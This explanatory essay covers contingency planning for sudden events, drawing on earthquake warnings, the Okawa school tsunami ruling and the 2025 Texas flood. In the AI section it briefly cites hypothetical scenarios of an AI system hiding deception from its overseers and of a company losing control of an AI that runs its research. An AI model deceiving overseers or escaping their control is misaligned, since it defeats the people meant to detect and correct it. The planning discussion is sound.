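# Planning for sudden AI failures and incidents

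## What makes an event sudden, and what a contingency plan can do about it

Contingency planning means deciding before an emergency who will do what. Railways, power companies, stock exchanges and governments all do it, and researchers now propose it for failures of artificial intelligence (AI). It is hardest for events that do their harm within seconds or hours, because the damage may be complete while the people with duties under the plan are still finding out what is happening. Afterwards, they often say that nobody could have responded in time. Whether this is true depends on how long a response takes and how much time there is before the harm is done, and disaster planners have ways of estimating both.

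### Fast, slow and no-notice events

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) distinguishes slow-onset from sudden-onset disasters in its definition of "disaster", part of a terminology that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2017. A slow-onset disaster emerges gradually; examples include drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease. A sudden-onset disaster follows a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a flash flood, a chemical explosion or a failure of critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't specify how long either takes. For planning, it is convenient to call an event rapid-onset if it develops in seconds to hours and slow-onset if it develops over weeks or years.

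The phrase "quickly or unexpectedly" combines two properties that often occur separately. A flash flood is quick, but it shouldn't be unexpected in a valley with a long record of floods. An event can also surprise everybody and then take months to do any harm.

*Explanation of No-Notice Incidents*, a chapter of evacuation guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), defines a little- or no-notice incident as one that "occurs unexpectedly or with minimal warning". Warning time is the interval between the first usable sign of an event and the harm it does, and in a no-notice event it is close to zero. Responders therefore cannot start emergency procedures early, move vehicles and supplies into place, or tell the public where to go, and they decide on an evacuation only after the event has begun. Events that usually follow a predictable course can also fall into this class. FHWA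 gives the example of a wildfire that breaks a fire line and heads for a populated area.

Sudden events can still be foreseeable, as FHWA points out in its findings on past evacuations. A town in fire country should expect wildfires in the fire season, and a town beside a main railway line that carries hazardous materials might expect a spill. Such towns can plan for the incident, even though they don't know which day it will happen and won't have time to assess the situation once it starts. Conversely, officials who get some warning may still have too little time, since an hour is plenty to close a road but far too little to empty a hospital. Washington Military Department's *All-Hazard Evacuation Annex*, part of Washington State's emergency planning, cautions that "notice" can mislead, because the time of day, the geography and the amount of coordination required may leave officials as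 short of time as if they had received no warning.

### The time condition

The general rule fits on one line. A response helps only if

detection time + decision time + action time < warning time.

The left-hand side is the response time. Earthquake warning shows how the rule works, because there one can calculate nearly every term.

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave: fast P-waves, which are usually weak, and slower S-waves, which do most of the damage. *Earthquake early warning* assumes that P-waves travel at 5.8 km/s and S-waves at 3.4 km/s near the surface. Instruments close to the rupture detect the P-waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's size, and an alert goes out by radio or internet, which is practically instantaneous by comparison. According to *Uttarakhand State Earthquake Early Warning System*, which describes a network in the Himalaya, a warning can succeed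 only if the S-waves take longer to arrive than the system takes to record enough shaking and process it.

Wang, Li and Song (2020), in *Threshold-based evolutionary magnitude estimation for an earthquake early warning system*, calculated warning times for south-west China. With stations about 20 km apart, three of them detect the earthquake within 5 seconds, and the system has a usable magnitude estimate at 8 seconds, at least for earthquakes below magnitude 6.5. If the damaging waves travel at 3.5 km/s, a place R kilometres from the source has R/3.5 − 8 seconds of warning. That is about 20 seconds at 100 km and zero at 28 km, the distance the waves cover in 8 seconds. People closer than 28 km feel the shaking before any alert exists, and seismologists call this area the blind zone.

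The original 8 seconds cover only detection. People also have to receive the alert and react to it. An article by the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2020) gives 2 to 3 seconds for the fastest public alerts in Japan and an average of 5 seconds for a person to respond. Adding 3 and 5 seconds to the original 8 brings the total to 16 seconds before people respond.

| Distance from the source | Damaging waves arrive at | Time left when the alert goes out (8 s) | Time left when a person starts to move (16 s) |
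|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5.7 s | none | none |
| 28 km | 8.0 s | none | none |
| 50 km | 14.3 s | 6.3 s | none |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 20.6 s | 12.6 s |
| 150 km | 42.9 s | 34.9 s | 26.9 s |

For a person, the blind zone extends to 56 km, twice as far as for a machine that acts as soon as the system issues an alert, and covers four times the area. These are round figures based on one set of assumptions, and alerts often take longer to arrive in practice.

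Twenty seconds is enough to do some useful things. A train on BART, the rail network of the San Francisco Bay Area, takes about 10 seconds to slow from 70 to 40 miles per hour, according to USGS. If it kept braking at that rate, a train 100 km from the earthquake would be moving at about 10 miles per hour when the damaging waves arrived. A derailment at that speed is a much less serious accident than one at 70. Men-Andrin Meier, a seismologist at Caltech, gave USGS other examples of quick actions: dropping under cover, putting down chemicals or saws, and backing away from warehouse racks.

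Nobody can evacuate a district in 20 seconds. Even clearing ten or fifteen city blocks, which FHWA counts as a local evacuation, requires routes, assembly areas, shelters, and a way for emergency vehicles to get in against the outbound flow. A plan to evacuate on an earthquake alert would therefore fail, however well people carried it out.

### Four options for the planner

Given the time condition, a planner has four options. The first is to get an earlier sign of the event, which raises the right-hand side. The second is to decide beforehand what to do, which cuts the decision time. The third is to have a machine act without waiting for people, which shortens the whole left-hand side. The fourth is to accept that the condition will sometimes fail and plan to limit the harm when it does.

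**Lengthening the warning** mostly requires better sensors in better places. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed recordings of the two large earthquakes that struck Türkiye on 6 February 2023 through warning software used in the United States. The software produced its first alert 4.6 seconds into the first earthquake, where instruments were close together, and 10.4 seconds into the second, where they were sparser. That difference of nearly 6 seconds adds about 20 km to the radius of the blind zone. Distance from the fault limits how much warning is possible. USGS notes that Mexico City lies several hundred miles from the main plate boundary and can receive a minute or more. A town on top of the fault would get little warning however the sensors were arranged.

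**Deciding in advance** is the purpose of a contingency plan, which states who does what when a specified event occurs. The plan relies on triggers and pre-authorised actions. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed beforehand, that starts a planned action. A pre-authorised action is a step that staff or a machine may take on that trigger without asking anyone. Together they let people settle what to do, and who has the right to do it, before an emergency. This reduces the time spent deciding during the emergency, but not the time needed to detect the problem or carry out the action.

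**Letting a machine act** removes most of the remaining delay. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* (2019) estimated how the US West Coast's warning system would have performed in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Computers at BART, the Bay Area's rail system, would have received the alert about 9 seconds into the earthquake, leaving 20 to 25 seconds to slow the trains before the worst shaking reached Oakland and San Francisco. People in those cities with a phone app would have had 15 to 20 seconds. Phone users in Santa Cruz, Monterey and San Jose, closer to the source, would have felt shaking before the alert arrived. Japan also first developed its warnings for trains, and stock exchanges use automatic trading pauses for much the same reason.

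But a machine acts just as quickly when it is wrong. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert generated an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the alert went out through the federal emergency system, an app and mobile phone operating systems.

**Limiting the damage beforehand** is the only option that works inside the blind zone. According to USGS, most earthquake deaths and injuries occur in areas of very strong shaking, which typically lie inside that zone. There the outcome depends on whether the buildings stand. A tally that USGS published in 2018 put reported spending on earthquake mitigation in the Bay Area since 1989 at more than 73 billion dollars. Some disaster researchers reject the phrase "sudden disaster" because, they argue, the hazard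 may arrive in seconds but the weakness that turns it into a disaster builds up over years. Their argument is good advice about where to spend money, but it is awkward as a definition because it makes every disaster slow and leaves no word for the difference between a drought and an explosion.

All four options require work before the event. This matters when people offer the excuse that something happened too fast. An event's speed can show that nobody had time to think of a response while it was under way, but judging whether somebody had time to prepare one requires looking at the months or years before.

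### Where to set a trigger

To be useful, a trigger usually has to go off before anyone is sure. Earthquakes show this conflict between speed and certainty unusually clearly, because a large one begins just as a small one does. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) therefore assumes that a warning system can only track an earthquake as it grows, and calculates the best possible warning from an ideal system with no delays of its own. Someone 100 km away who asks for an alert at light shaking (2 per cent of the acceleration of gravity) can get it about 4 seconds after the earthquake starts, more than 24 seconds before the damaging waves arrive. Someone 65 km away who wants alerts only for strong shaking (10 per cent) must wait about 18 seconds, until the earthquake is clearly on its way to magnitude 8. The damaging waves reach that person at 18.6 seconds,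 which leaves about half a second to use the alert. In general, Minson and colleagues found that people who ask for alerts at low levels of shaking get more robust warnings, and on average longer ones, than people who wait for strong shaking.

The delay is longest for the most severe events. In a replay of the magnitude-8 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008, Wang and colleagues' proposed method needed 12.3 seconds to reach a stable estimate, compared with 8 seconds for a moderate earthquake.

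*The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019) concludes that alerting people at levels of shaking well below those that cause damage produces many false alarms, but misses the fewest dangerous earthquakes and performs best overall. That result depends on false alarms doing little harm, as when a train is delayed by a few minutes or someone crouches under a desk for nothing. When an action does more harm or is hard to undo, planners have to set a higher trigger and either accept more missed events or look for a smaller first step that staff can take on weaker evidence. A pre-authorised action should therefore be one that its owners can take wrongly several times without serious harm.

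Similar measures have been proposed for AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, set "triggers" that would activate them, and hold regular drills. It also describes a hypothetical scenario in which a trigger could fail. Evaluators test a powerful AI system and find that it is close to being able to reliably deceive its overseers. The system generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were planning a deception. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows that the requirement for a trigger to be "observable" is harder to meet in AI than in seismology, because an AI system might hide the behavior that should activate the plan.

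### What "sudden" means for AI

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day.

People use "sudden" for two different problems with AI systems, and the two halves of UNDRR's phrase separate them fairly well. One is the fast incident, an AI failure that unfolds faster than the people responsible can follow. An agent can take many steps while an engineer reads one message, and many agents can work at once, at night, on systems that belong to somebody else. The first signs may look like an ordinary outage or a routine break-in, so detection takes up much of the available time before anyone has considered what to do. The reasoning about earthquakes applies here almost unchanged.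 The useful measures are automatic limits, authority for whoever is on duty to shut a system down, and restrictions, set beforehand, on what an agent can access.

A discontinuous capability gain is an increase in what AI can do that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. A developer may discover one before it has caused any harm. Harm comes later, if someone misuses the new ability or the system itself acts on it, and the interval may be weeks or months. But the responses are slow too. Wasil and colleagues recommend protecting model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, before sufficiently capable systems exist, because a theft could seriously weaken any later response by the government. A developer that starts on such protections only after a surprising test result may not finish them in time, even with months of warning.

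The usual trigger for responding to this kind of suddenness is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will require stronger safeguards. People disagree about how often AI progress jumps and how often it rises steeply but steadily. Either way, a threshold helps only if the safeguards are ready, or nearly ready, when a model crosses it.

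A sudden jump in AI ability can also lead to an incident. In a scenario from Wasil and colleagues, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. Under pressure from competitors, the company hands over much of its research to the new system and then loses control of the system.

Slower threats, such as gradual dependence on AI, need different treatment. A hospital or a ministry may pass one task after another to AI systems until few of its staff could do the work unaided. Each step is small and probably sensible, and no date marks the beginning of the emergency. The time condition is easy to meet because the organisation has years to act, but without agreement that there is a problem, nothing limits the decision time. Jiménez Alonso, in *Slow onset disasters*, describes the same difficulty with climate disasters, where communities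 have the opportunity to prepare but don't use it because the threat doesn't seem urgent. Pre-authorised action is of little help while people still dispute whether anything needs doing. Regular measurement might help, for instance through a yearly exercise in which staff do the work without the AI, with an agreed level of failure at which the organisation must retrain people.

Dependence on AI also makes fast incidents worse. The simplest emergency measure for a misbehaving AI system is to switch it off, but an organisation can do that without disrupting its work only while it has people who can take over.

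## The 2011 tsunami in Japan and the ruling on Okawa Elementary School

A tsunami usually gives people more time to react than the earthquake that causes it, because the wave travels far more slowly than the shaking. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude-9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that left around 20,000 people dead or missing. Officials issued their first warning within three minutes, but it greatly underestimated the wave's height. At Okawa Elementary School, in the city of Ishinomaki, the water arrived 51 minutes after the earthquake and killed 72 of the 76 children still in the teachers' care. Parents sued, and the courts had to decide whether the fault lay in the teachers' actions that afternoon or in the plan the school had written a year earlier.

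### A fast estimate that was wrong

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The Japan Meteorological Agency sent a public earthquake alert 8.6 seconds after its instruments detected the first seismic waves, and the region's bullet trains braked automatically. The agency issued the tsunami warning at 14:49.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains how the agency could issue a warning so quickly. The agency simulates tsunamis in advance for earthquakes of many sizes and locations, and stores the results. After a real earthquake, its computers estimate the location and magnitude, find the closest stored case and read off the expected heights for each of 66 stretches of coast. On 11 March this method predicted 6 m for Miyagi, the prefecture that includes Ishinomaki, and 3 m for neighbouring Iwate and Fukushima. Gauges at four places on that coast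 later recorded at least 8 m before the water damaged them, and the tsunami left traces on land as high as 16 m at Ofunato, in Iwate.

The error came from the magnitude, which the agency first put at 7.9. An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 releases about 45 times as much energy as one of 7.9. The agency's quick method measures the largest swing in seismic waves that take up to about five seconds per cycle. A huge earthquake produces much stronger slow waves than a magnitude-8 one, but its fast waves are hardly any bigger, so the method gives both about the same magnitude. The figure also matched the magnitude of 7 to 8 that researchers expected in that area, and the agency accepted it.

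A slower measure, the moment magnitude, uses the slow waves and normally takes about 15 minutes to calculate. That day the shaking exceeded the range of most of the instruments, and the agency could not calculate a value until about 50 minutes after the earthquake, using recordings from around the world. At about 15:10 a GPS buoy 10 km off the port of Kamaishi recorded a rapid rise in the water. In response, the agency raised its forecast at 15:14 to more than 10 m for Miyagi and 6 m for Iwate and Fukushima. At 15:30 it extended the forecast of more than 10 m to the coast from Iwate to Chiba, near Tokyo. Pressure gauges on the sea floor farther out might have shown the wave sooner, but the agency had no procedure for using them.

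Not everyone received the correction. Lies (2016) reported for Reuters that warnings in 2011 went out mostly by television, radio and city officials. Some of these channels failed in the power cuts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*, and an official in the city of Iwaki recalled that many residents had heard no broadcasts. According to the timeline in the Okawa judgment, published by Courts of Japan, the public broadcaster NHK showed the 15:14 forecast as a television caption straight away, but its announcers didn't read it aloud, on television or radio, until 15:32. For those 18 minutes, people without electricity who were listening to NHK on battery radios had only the old figure.

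The agency later concluded that early reports of small waves may have persuaded people that they needn't leave. NHK, for example, told listeners that a 50 cm tsunami had reached the Ishinomaki coast at 14:52. Cyranoski reported in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* that Akira Nagai, who headed the agency's earthquake and tsunami observations, acknowledged that the mistaken forecast "led to a slow evacuation".

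The low forecast also affected what courts expected of people. The tsunami killed 25 trainees and a staff member of a driving school in Yamamoto, also in Miyagi. According to an article published by Kamakura City, the court held that a forecast of 6 m had not yet made the danger foreseeable at the school, which was 750 m inland behind a 6.2 m seawall. It found the company running the school liable only because instructors later heard a fire engine's crew calling on people to evacuate.

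### Why words replaced numbers

The agency introduced a new system in March 2013. It kept the three-minute target for the first warning, because waiting for a better estimate would leave people less time to escape. But if the estimated magnitude may be too low, forecasters now assume the largest earthquake they consider possible in that area. The first warning then describes the expected wave as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height in metres, and compares it with the 2011 disaster. The agency gives heights about 15 minutes later, once it has a moment magnitude.

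People compare a forecast height in metres with the nearest seawall, as the driving-school case illustrates, but in the first minutes of a very large earthquake the agency has no estimate accurate enough for that comparison. The agency decided against publishing its best guess and correcting it later, because the correction may not reach people, for instance if the electricity fails. The first warning therefore has to be safe to act on even if it is the only one people receive.

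The agency made other changes for the same reason. When it gives heights in figures, it announces the top of each range, so a forecast of between 3 and 5 m goes out as "5 m". If the first waves are much smaller than forecast, it reports "Currently Observing" instead of the height. It also installed 80 seismometers that can record very strong shaking without going off scale, and it now runs quick checks for whether it has underestimated an earthquake's magnitude. One of these checks, applied to the 2011 recordings, gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds.

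The drawback is that some towns will evacuate for a wave much smaller than the warning implied. Leaving home for several hours on a winter night is a greater burden than crouching under a desk for a false earthquake alert, and people who have evacuated unnecessarily a few times may stop evacuating. The agency has judged that risk smaller than the risk of falsely reassuring people again with a low estimate.

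### Fifty-one minutes at Okawa

Okawa Elementary School stood 3.7 km from the sea but only about 200 m from the bank of the Kitakami River, on ground 1 to 1.5 m above sea level. The city's tsunami hazard map showed it outside the flood zone, and the city had listed it as a tsunami shelter. The principal was on leave on 11 March, so the deputy principal was in charge. The table lists the official warnings alongside the events at the school that afternoon, as the High Court reconstructed them.

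| Time | Warnings | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | Earthquake | Pupils get under their desks, then go out to the yard |
| 14:49 to 14:52 | First tsunami warning; city loudspeakers repeat it without a height | A loudspeaker stands in the corner of the yard |
| Shortly before 15:00 | | All 103 pupils and 11 staff are in the yard |
| 15:10 | City loudspeakers repeat the warning | Staff hand children over to parents and discuss where to go |
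| 15:14 | Miyagi forecast rises to more than 10 m | Discussion continues |
| 15:30 to 15:35 | NHK announcers first read out the new forecast (15:32) | Staff lead the remaining 76 pupils out of the yard |
| 15:37 | | The tsunami reaches the school |

The High Court put the children's wait at about 35 minutes, counting from when everyone had assembled. Press reports often say 45 or 50 minutes, counting from the earthquake. The tsunami killed 72 of the 76 pupils and 10 of the 11 staff. It also killed two pupils who had been absent or had left early, bringing the number of pupils killed to 74.

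The staff recognised the danger and discussed where to go. A senior teacher, the only one of them to survive, proposed early on that everyone climb the steep hill beside the yard. Colleagues objected that aftershocks might bring the slope down, and there were 20 noticeable aftershocks by 15:30. The deputy principal asked local residents for their opinion, and the head of the neighbourhood association told him that the water would never come that far. He eventually settled for a road junction 150 m away and 6.7 m above sea level. The tsunami came over the river bank as the group set out. The water beside the junction rose to about 7.5 m, so they would probably not have been safe there either.

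The mistaken first forecast explains little of the delay in evacuating. Two days before the tsunami, after a smaller earthquake, the principal had told the deputy and the senior teacher that the school could not withstand a wave of more than 5 m and that they would have to flee up the hill. He added that the footing there was bad and that they should find somewhere better, but the three did not settle on a place. The first forecast for Miyagi was too low, but at 6 m it was already above the principal's limit. The deputy was following the news by radio, and the High Court inferred that he and the senior teacher were considering a move from the first loudspeaker announcement onwards.

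A hillside called the Bat Forest, more than 20 m above sea level, was a suitable place to evacuate to. All the school's pupils had attended a tree-planting there in 2007, and the youngest could walk there in about 20 minutes. The warning time was 51 minutes, and assembling everybody took about 14. Allowing for the walk, that left about 17 minutes for the decision, about half of what the staff used.

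### The comparison with Kamaishi

People often contrast Okawa with Kamaishi, a port in Iwate whose schools had drilled for tsunamis for years and where nearly all the schoolchildren survived. Schools in Kamaishi had less time than Okawa to wait and see how serious things were, and a lower first forecast, so their habit of leaving at once probably saved lives. NHK was already reporting water over the quays at Kamaishi between 15:15 and 15:20, and the gauge in the port recorded 4.2 m at 15:21, a quarter of an hour before the wave reached Okawa. The first forecast was 3 m for Iwate and 6 m for Miyagi, Okawa's prefecture.

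Differences in geography and local belief still weaken the comparison between Kamaishi and Okawa. Kamaishi lies directly on the sea, with hills close behind it. People at Okawa could not see the sea, and the great tsunamis of 1611, 1896, 1933 and 1960 had done no damage in their village. The High Court held that this record was no guide. Engineers did not finish joining the small river that ran past the village to the much larger Kitakami until 1934, after the first three of these tsunamis. The 1960 wave came from Chile, so no earthquake in Japan had shaken the river bank before it arrived. But the residents trusted the record, and 175 of the 209 people in the district that afternoon, excluding those at the school, died even though no teacher was telling them to wait. The comparison is also unfair because it sets a whole city's schools, famous for their success, against a single school famous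 for its failure.

The events at Okawa itself are better evidence about drills. The court found signs that staff had smoothly carried out the early steps in the school's emergency manual, which were to get the children under desks, move them to the yard and call the roll. Staff got stuck at the first step the manual didn't settle. More practice with the same manual would have brought the children to the yard sooner, but they would have waited there longer because that step would still have been unsettled.

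### Three rulings

The parents of 23 of the children sued the city, which ran the school, and Miyagi Prefecture, which paid the teachers. The Sendai District Court ruled for the parents on 26 October 2016 and awarded about 1,427 million yen. The superintendent of education set out the court's narrow grounds in Miyagi Prefecture's *石巻市立大川小学校訴訟への対応について*. The court found that the staff had breached no duty before the earthquake, or after it until 15:30. By then, a city loudspeaker car had driven past announcing that the tsunami had passed through the pine woods near the river mouth, so the teachers knew it was coming. The court faulted them for then heading to the junction. The hill was only two minutes' walk away, according to a press report in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive.

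Both sides appealed. On 26 April 2018 the Sendai High Court raised the award to about 1,436 million yen, a figure given in Miyagi Prefecture's *石巻市立大川小学校国家賠償等請求事件に係る最高裁判所の決定について*. It also changed the basis of liability, finding fault in the manual and making no ruling on how the teachers had behaved after the earthquake.

The High Court started from a school safety law, in force since April 2009, that requires every school to have an emergency manual suited to its own circumstances. Government seismologists had estimated a 99 per cent chance of a large earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. In February 2010 the city's board of education asked all its schools to get their plans ready for the coming school year, which in practice meant by 30 April. The court held that from that date the principal, the deputy and the senior teacher had a duty to the children to have a manual that named a place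 to evacuate to from the schoolyard after a tsunami warning, with the route and method for getting there. It also held that the board had a duty to check the manual.

Okawa's manual listed only "nearby vacant land, parks, etc." as evacuation sites. The former deputy principal who wrote those words testified that he was thinking of a car park and a playground, both on ground about as low as the school's. The word "tsunami" had been in the manual since the 2007 edition, but a committee report published by Ishinomaki City found that the school had not seriously considered that one might come. Inspectors visited in 2010 and made no comment. The school also had no agreed procedure with parents for handing over children in an emergency, so staff were busy with handovers while they were trying to decide where to go.

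The court concluded that a manual naming the Bat Forest would have saved the children. It estimated that the tsunami from the earthquake the city was planning for would take at least 28 minutes to reach the school. A group that left when the loudspeaker announcement came at 14:52 would have reached the Bat Forest about two minutes before such a wave arrived, but a group that took until 15:00 to assemble would still have been on the road. Even in the expected earthquake, which was smaller than the real one, there would have been no time for a discussion in the yard.

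The High Court thought that a manual should not name the hill as an evacuation site, because the prefecture had classed the slope as liable to collapse in an earthquake. The district court, however, blamed the teachers for not climbing it. These views are compatible, because the hill was the only choice with seven minutes left, even though the forest was the better choice with half an hour.

The Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal on 10 October 2019. According to Jiji Press' *大川小遺族の勝訴確定* (2019), the court gave no detailed reasons, and this was the first final judgment in the 2011 tsunami cases to find fault with preparations made before the disaster.

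### The hazard map and the duty to question it

The main objection to the High Court's ruling is that it requires a school principal to know better than the experts. The tsunami map came from a prefectural simulation of a magnitude-8.0 earthquake. In that simulation, the wave ran up the river past the school at a height of less than 3 m, well below the top of the bank, which was about 5 m high, and the water coming overland stopped 700 m short of the school. School officials called the disaster unpredictable for this reason, according to an editorial in The Japan Times (2016). The Japan Times (2016) also reported an earlier case in which a court found another Miyagi school liable for a nine-year-old's death because her way home crossed a mapped flood zone. One could naturally conclude that a school outside the zone was not liable.

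The High Court replied that the map could show where to expect water but not where people would be safe. The experts who made the simulation had described its results as approximate and advised a closer look at individual buildings, and a note on the map said that uncoloured areas might flood too. The simulation also did not account for earthquake damage to the river bank. An earthquake in 1978 had lowered the crest of that bank by about 80 cm, and the earthquake the city expected would shake it harder. Engineers knew of three other Japanese rivers where a bank had failed in an earthquake and a tsunami had come through.

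Much of this needed no expertise. The city's river flood map showed the school under 0.5 to 1 m of water if the bank broke, and marked it as unusable as a shelter. The city had also listed several neighbourhoods along the same bank for tsunami evacuation, although the tsunami map showed them as dry. Someone comparing these documents would have seen that they conflicted.

The court set a high standard because the law required parents to send their children to the school, and the children had to obey their teachers in an emergency. Those responsible for the school therefore needed to know far more than the average resident, and sometimes had to examine official information critically. The court also refused to let the city rely on its own mistake in listing the school as a shelter.

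This argument is convincing against the city, because the city had drawn up the maps, ran the school and was supposed to check the manual. It is harsher on the principal, who asked a city official in February 2011 whether a tsunami might come through or over the bank. The official answered that according to the calculations it would not, but the court took the question as a sign that the principal had foreseen the danger. This gives principals an unfortunate incentive not to ask about risks, since asking can create evidence against them, although the city and the prefecture had to pay the damages in this case, not the principal.

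Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. *大川小学校津波訴訟控訴審判決の教育法的分析*, an education-law analysis of the judgment, lists four who question whether the danger was foreseeable and one, Shigeto Yonemura, who approves. It suggests that the court derived a new duty from the school safety law because earlier case law offered little basis for liability for inadequate preparations. The court's reasoning also relied largely on the earthquake weakening the riverbank, but on the day the tsunami came over the top of the bank, and government engineers thought that the earthquake alone had probably not caused a major collapse. The court replied that the water had destroyed any evidence that could show whether it had.

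This hardly matters for the plan, because a walk to the Bat Forest would have protected the children whether the bank broke or the water came over it. The best defence of the judgment is that the school didn't need to predict the flood better than the prefecture had. It only needed somewhere to go if the prediction was wrong, and an unnecessary evacuation would have meant spending a cold afternoon on a hillside.

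## The Texas flood of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, flash floods in central Texas killed at least 135 people, most of them along the Guadalupe River in Kerr County. Twenty-eight died at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near the small community of Hunt: 25 campers, two counsellors and the camp's co-director, Dick Eastland. Unlike the first tsunami forecast in Japan, the official warning was good enough to act on. It named Hunt and reached phones at the camp nearly two hours before the river became dangerous.

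The fullest account is the Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), which draws on more than 150 interviews and on data from Eastland's phone and watch. It leaves the question of legal responsibility to the courts.

### The warnings and the river

At 1:18 p.m. on 3 July, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch, which means conditions favour flooding. It forecast 1 to 3 inches of rain, with 5 to 7 inches in isolated places. The upper Guadalupe basin received about 10 to 15 inches. At 1:14 a.m. the next day, the service issued a flash flood warning, which tells people to act, and said that Hunt "will experience flash flooding".

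The river gauge at Hunt read about 10 feet around 3:00 a.m. and peaked at 37.52 feet at 5:10. The river rose from 14 to 29.5 feet within 60 minutes, or about 3 inches a minute, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Texas summer camp where an Alabama girl drowned may remain closed* (2026). The Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent category, only after 4 a.m. By then the river had carried away Eastland's car with campers inside.

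### Where the warning stopped

**The forecasters** underestimated the rain but warned Hunt in time. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) found that the warning came an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage near Hunt. Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, had 26 minutes, short of the service's goal of 65. The local forecast office had no full-time meteorologist for coordinating with officials, but staff told the investigators that vacancies hadn't affected their forecasts or alerts, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*.

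Kerr County's plan called for "Increased Readiness" under a flood watch and "High Readiness", which could include evacuating low-lying areas, under a flash flood warning. But the emergency coordinator was ill in bed on a day of approved leave, and the county judge, who heads the county's emergency management, was away at his lake house. Nobody from the county is known to have joined the state's briefing on the morning of 3 July. The plan named the fire marshal as the coordinator's successor, but the state official who tried to reach the coordinator that day knew of no delegate. The sheriff went to bed seeing no reason to raise the readiness level. The state couldn't order an evacuation because Texas law reserves that power for local officials.

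Several people at Camp Mystic received the warning on their phones, despite unreliable mobile coverage. They included the three senior counsellors, who were allowed to keep their phones. The night watchman knew of the warning by 1:20. Edward Eastland, Dick's son and a director of the camp, testified that he received an alert at about 1:00 but slept through it, according to FOX 4's *Camp Mystic faces court battle as families seek to block reopening*. Counsellors in the cabins had neither phones nor walkie-talkies.

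The camp had no procedure for responding to a flood watch or warning. Dick Eastland was awake and checking the radar. He knew a great deal about floods, having sat on the river authority's board and helped establish the region's flood alert system after a flood in 1987. At 1:45 he woke Edward to help move boats and equipment away from the water. At about 2:30, two counsellors ran through the storm to the office to report water in their cabins. The Eastlands inspected the cabins, decided that the water was running off the hill behind them, and told the counsellors to use towels. Dick ordered the first evacuation at about 3:00, after the gate guard radioed that her cabin was flooding.

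Detection took a few minutes, and the decision took more than an hour and a half. The camp's written instructions made this delay more dangerous because campers on the low ground had to "stay in their cabins unless told otherwise by the office". The instructions also described all cabins as being in "high, safe locations". The fire instructions on the same page were much better because they named the flagpole as the meeting point and specified where each counsellor should walk.

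State rules already required a written procedure for evacuating every building. On 2 July, two days before the flood, a state inspector recorded that the camp complied. Inspectors were sanitation specialists who checked that a plan existed and was posted but did not judge its contents. Okawa's inspectors had likewise approved a manual that named no usable place to evacuate to.

### Thirteen cabins in the same flood

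The clearest comparison is among thirteen of the camp's cabins. They housed younger girls on low ground called the Flats, and they emptied at different times and in different ways.

| Cabins | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bug House, Look Inn, Hang Out | From about 3:00, three men move the girls; most ride, some walk | None |
| Tumble Inn I and II | The same men drive the girls out through ankle-deep water | None |
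| Jumble House | Counsellors ask whether to go; the campers walk | One camper, who went back for something |
| Nut Hut, Chatterbox | Counsellors and campers leave on their own initiative | None |
| Giggle Box, Wiggle Inn | Still occupied when the water rises; some girls leave by a window, others float on mattresses into the rafters | None |
| Twins I and II | The girls wait; counsellors finally push them out through doors and windows | 11 campers |
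| Bubble Inn | The girls wait; Dick Eastland apparently loads everyone into his car, which the river sweeps away | 13 campers, two counsellors and Eastland |

The evacuation started late, at 3:00, and the method did as much harm as the delay. Three men with three vehicles cleared five cabins in a little over half an hour. At that rate, clearing all thirteen would have taken about an hour and a half, but the water was too deep for driving by about 3:40. On foot, every cabin could have left at once, and the Texas Legislature concluded that all the campers could still have reached higher ground that way at 3:00. Nobody ordered an evacuation over the loudspeaker system in the camp office, which staff used every night to play a bugle call at bedtime. At least 39 adults besides the cabin counsellors were on that side of the camp, but most of them had no role in an evacuation.

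The cabins were in different locations, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. Eight backed onto a steep bluff, including every cabin whose occupants got out in time. The other five stood across the road. Bubble Inn and the Twins also housed the youngest girls and had two counsellors each instead of the usual three. Leaving was probably harder for them than for Nut Hut once the water was high, but the difference would have mattered much less an hour earlier.

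An evacuation plan would also have needed a safe destination. The men sent the girls to Rec Hall, a large wooden building on slightly higher ground, which the camp had used in the 1987 flood. The girls there survived by climbing to an indoor balcony, and the water stopped inches below it. A written plan based on the 1987 flood could have sent many more children to the same building instead of up the hill, which would have been safer.

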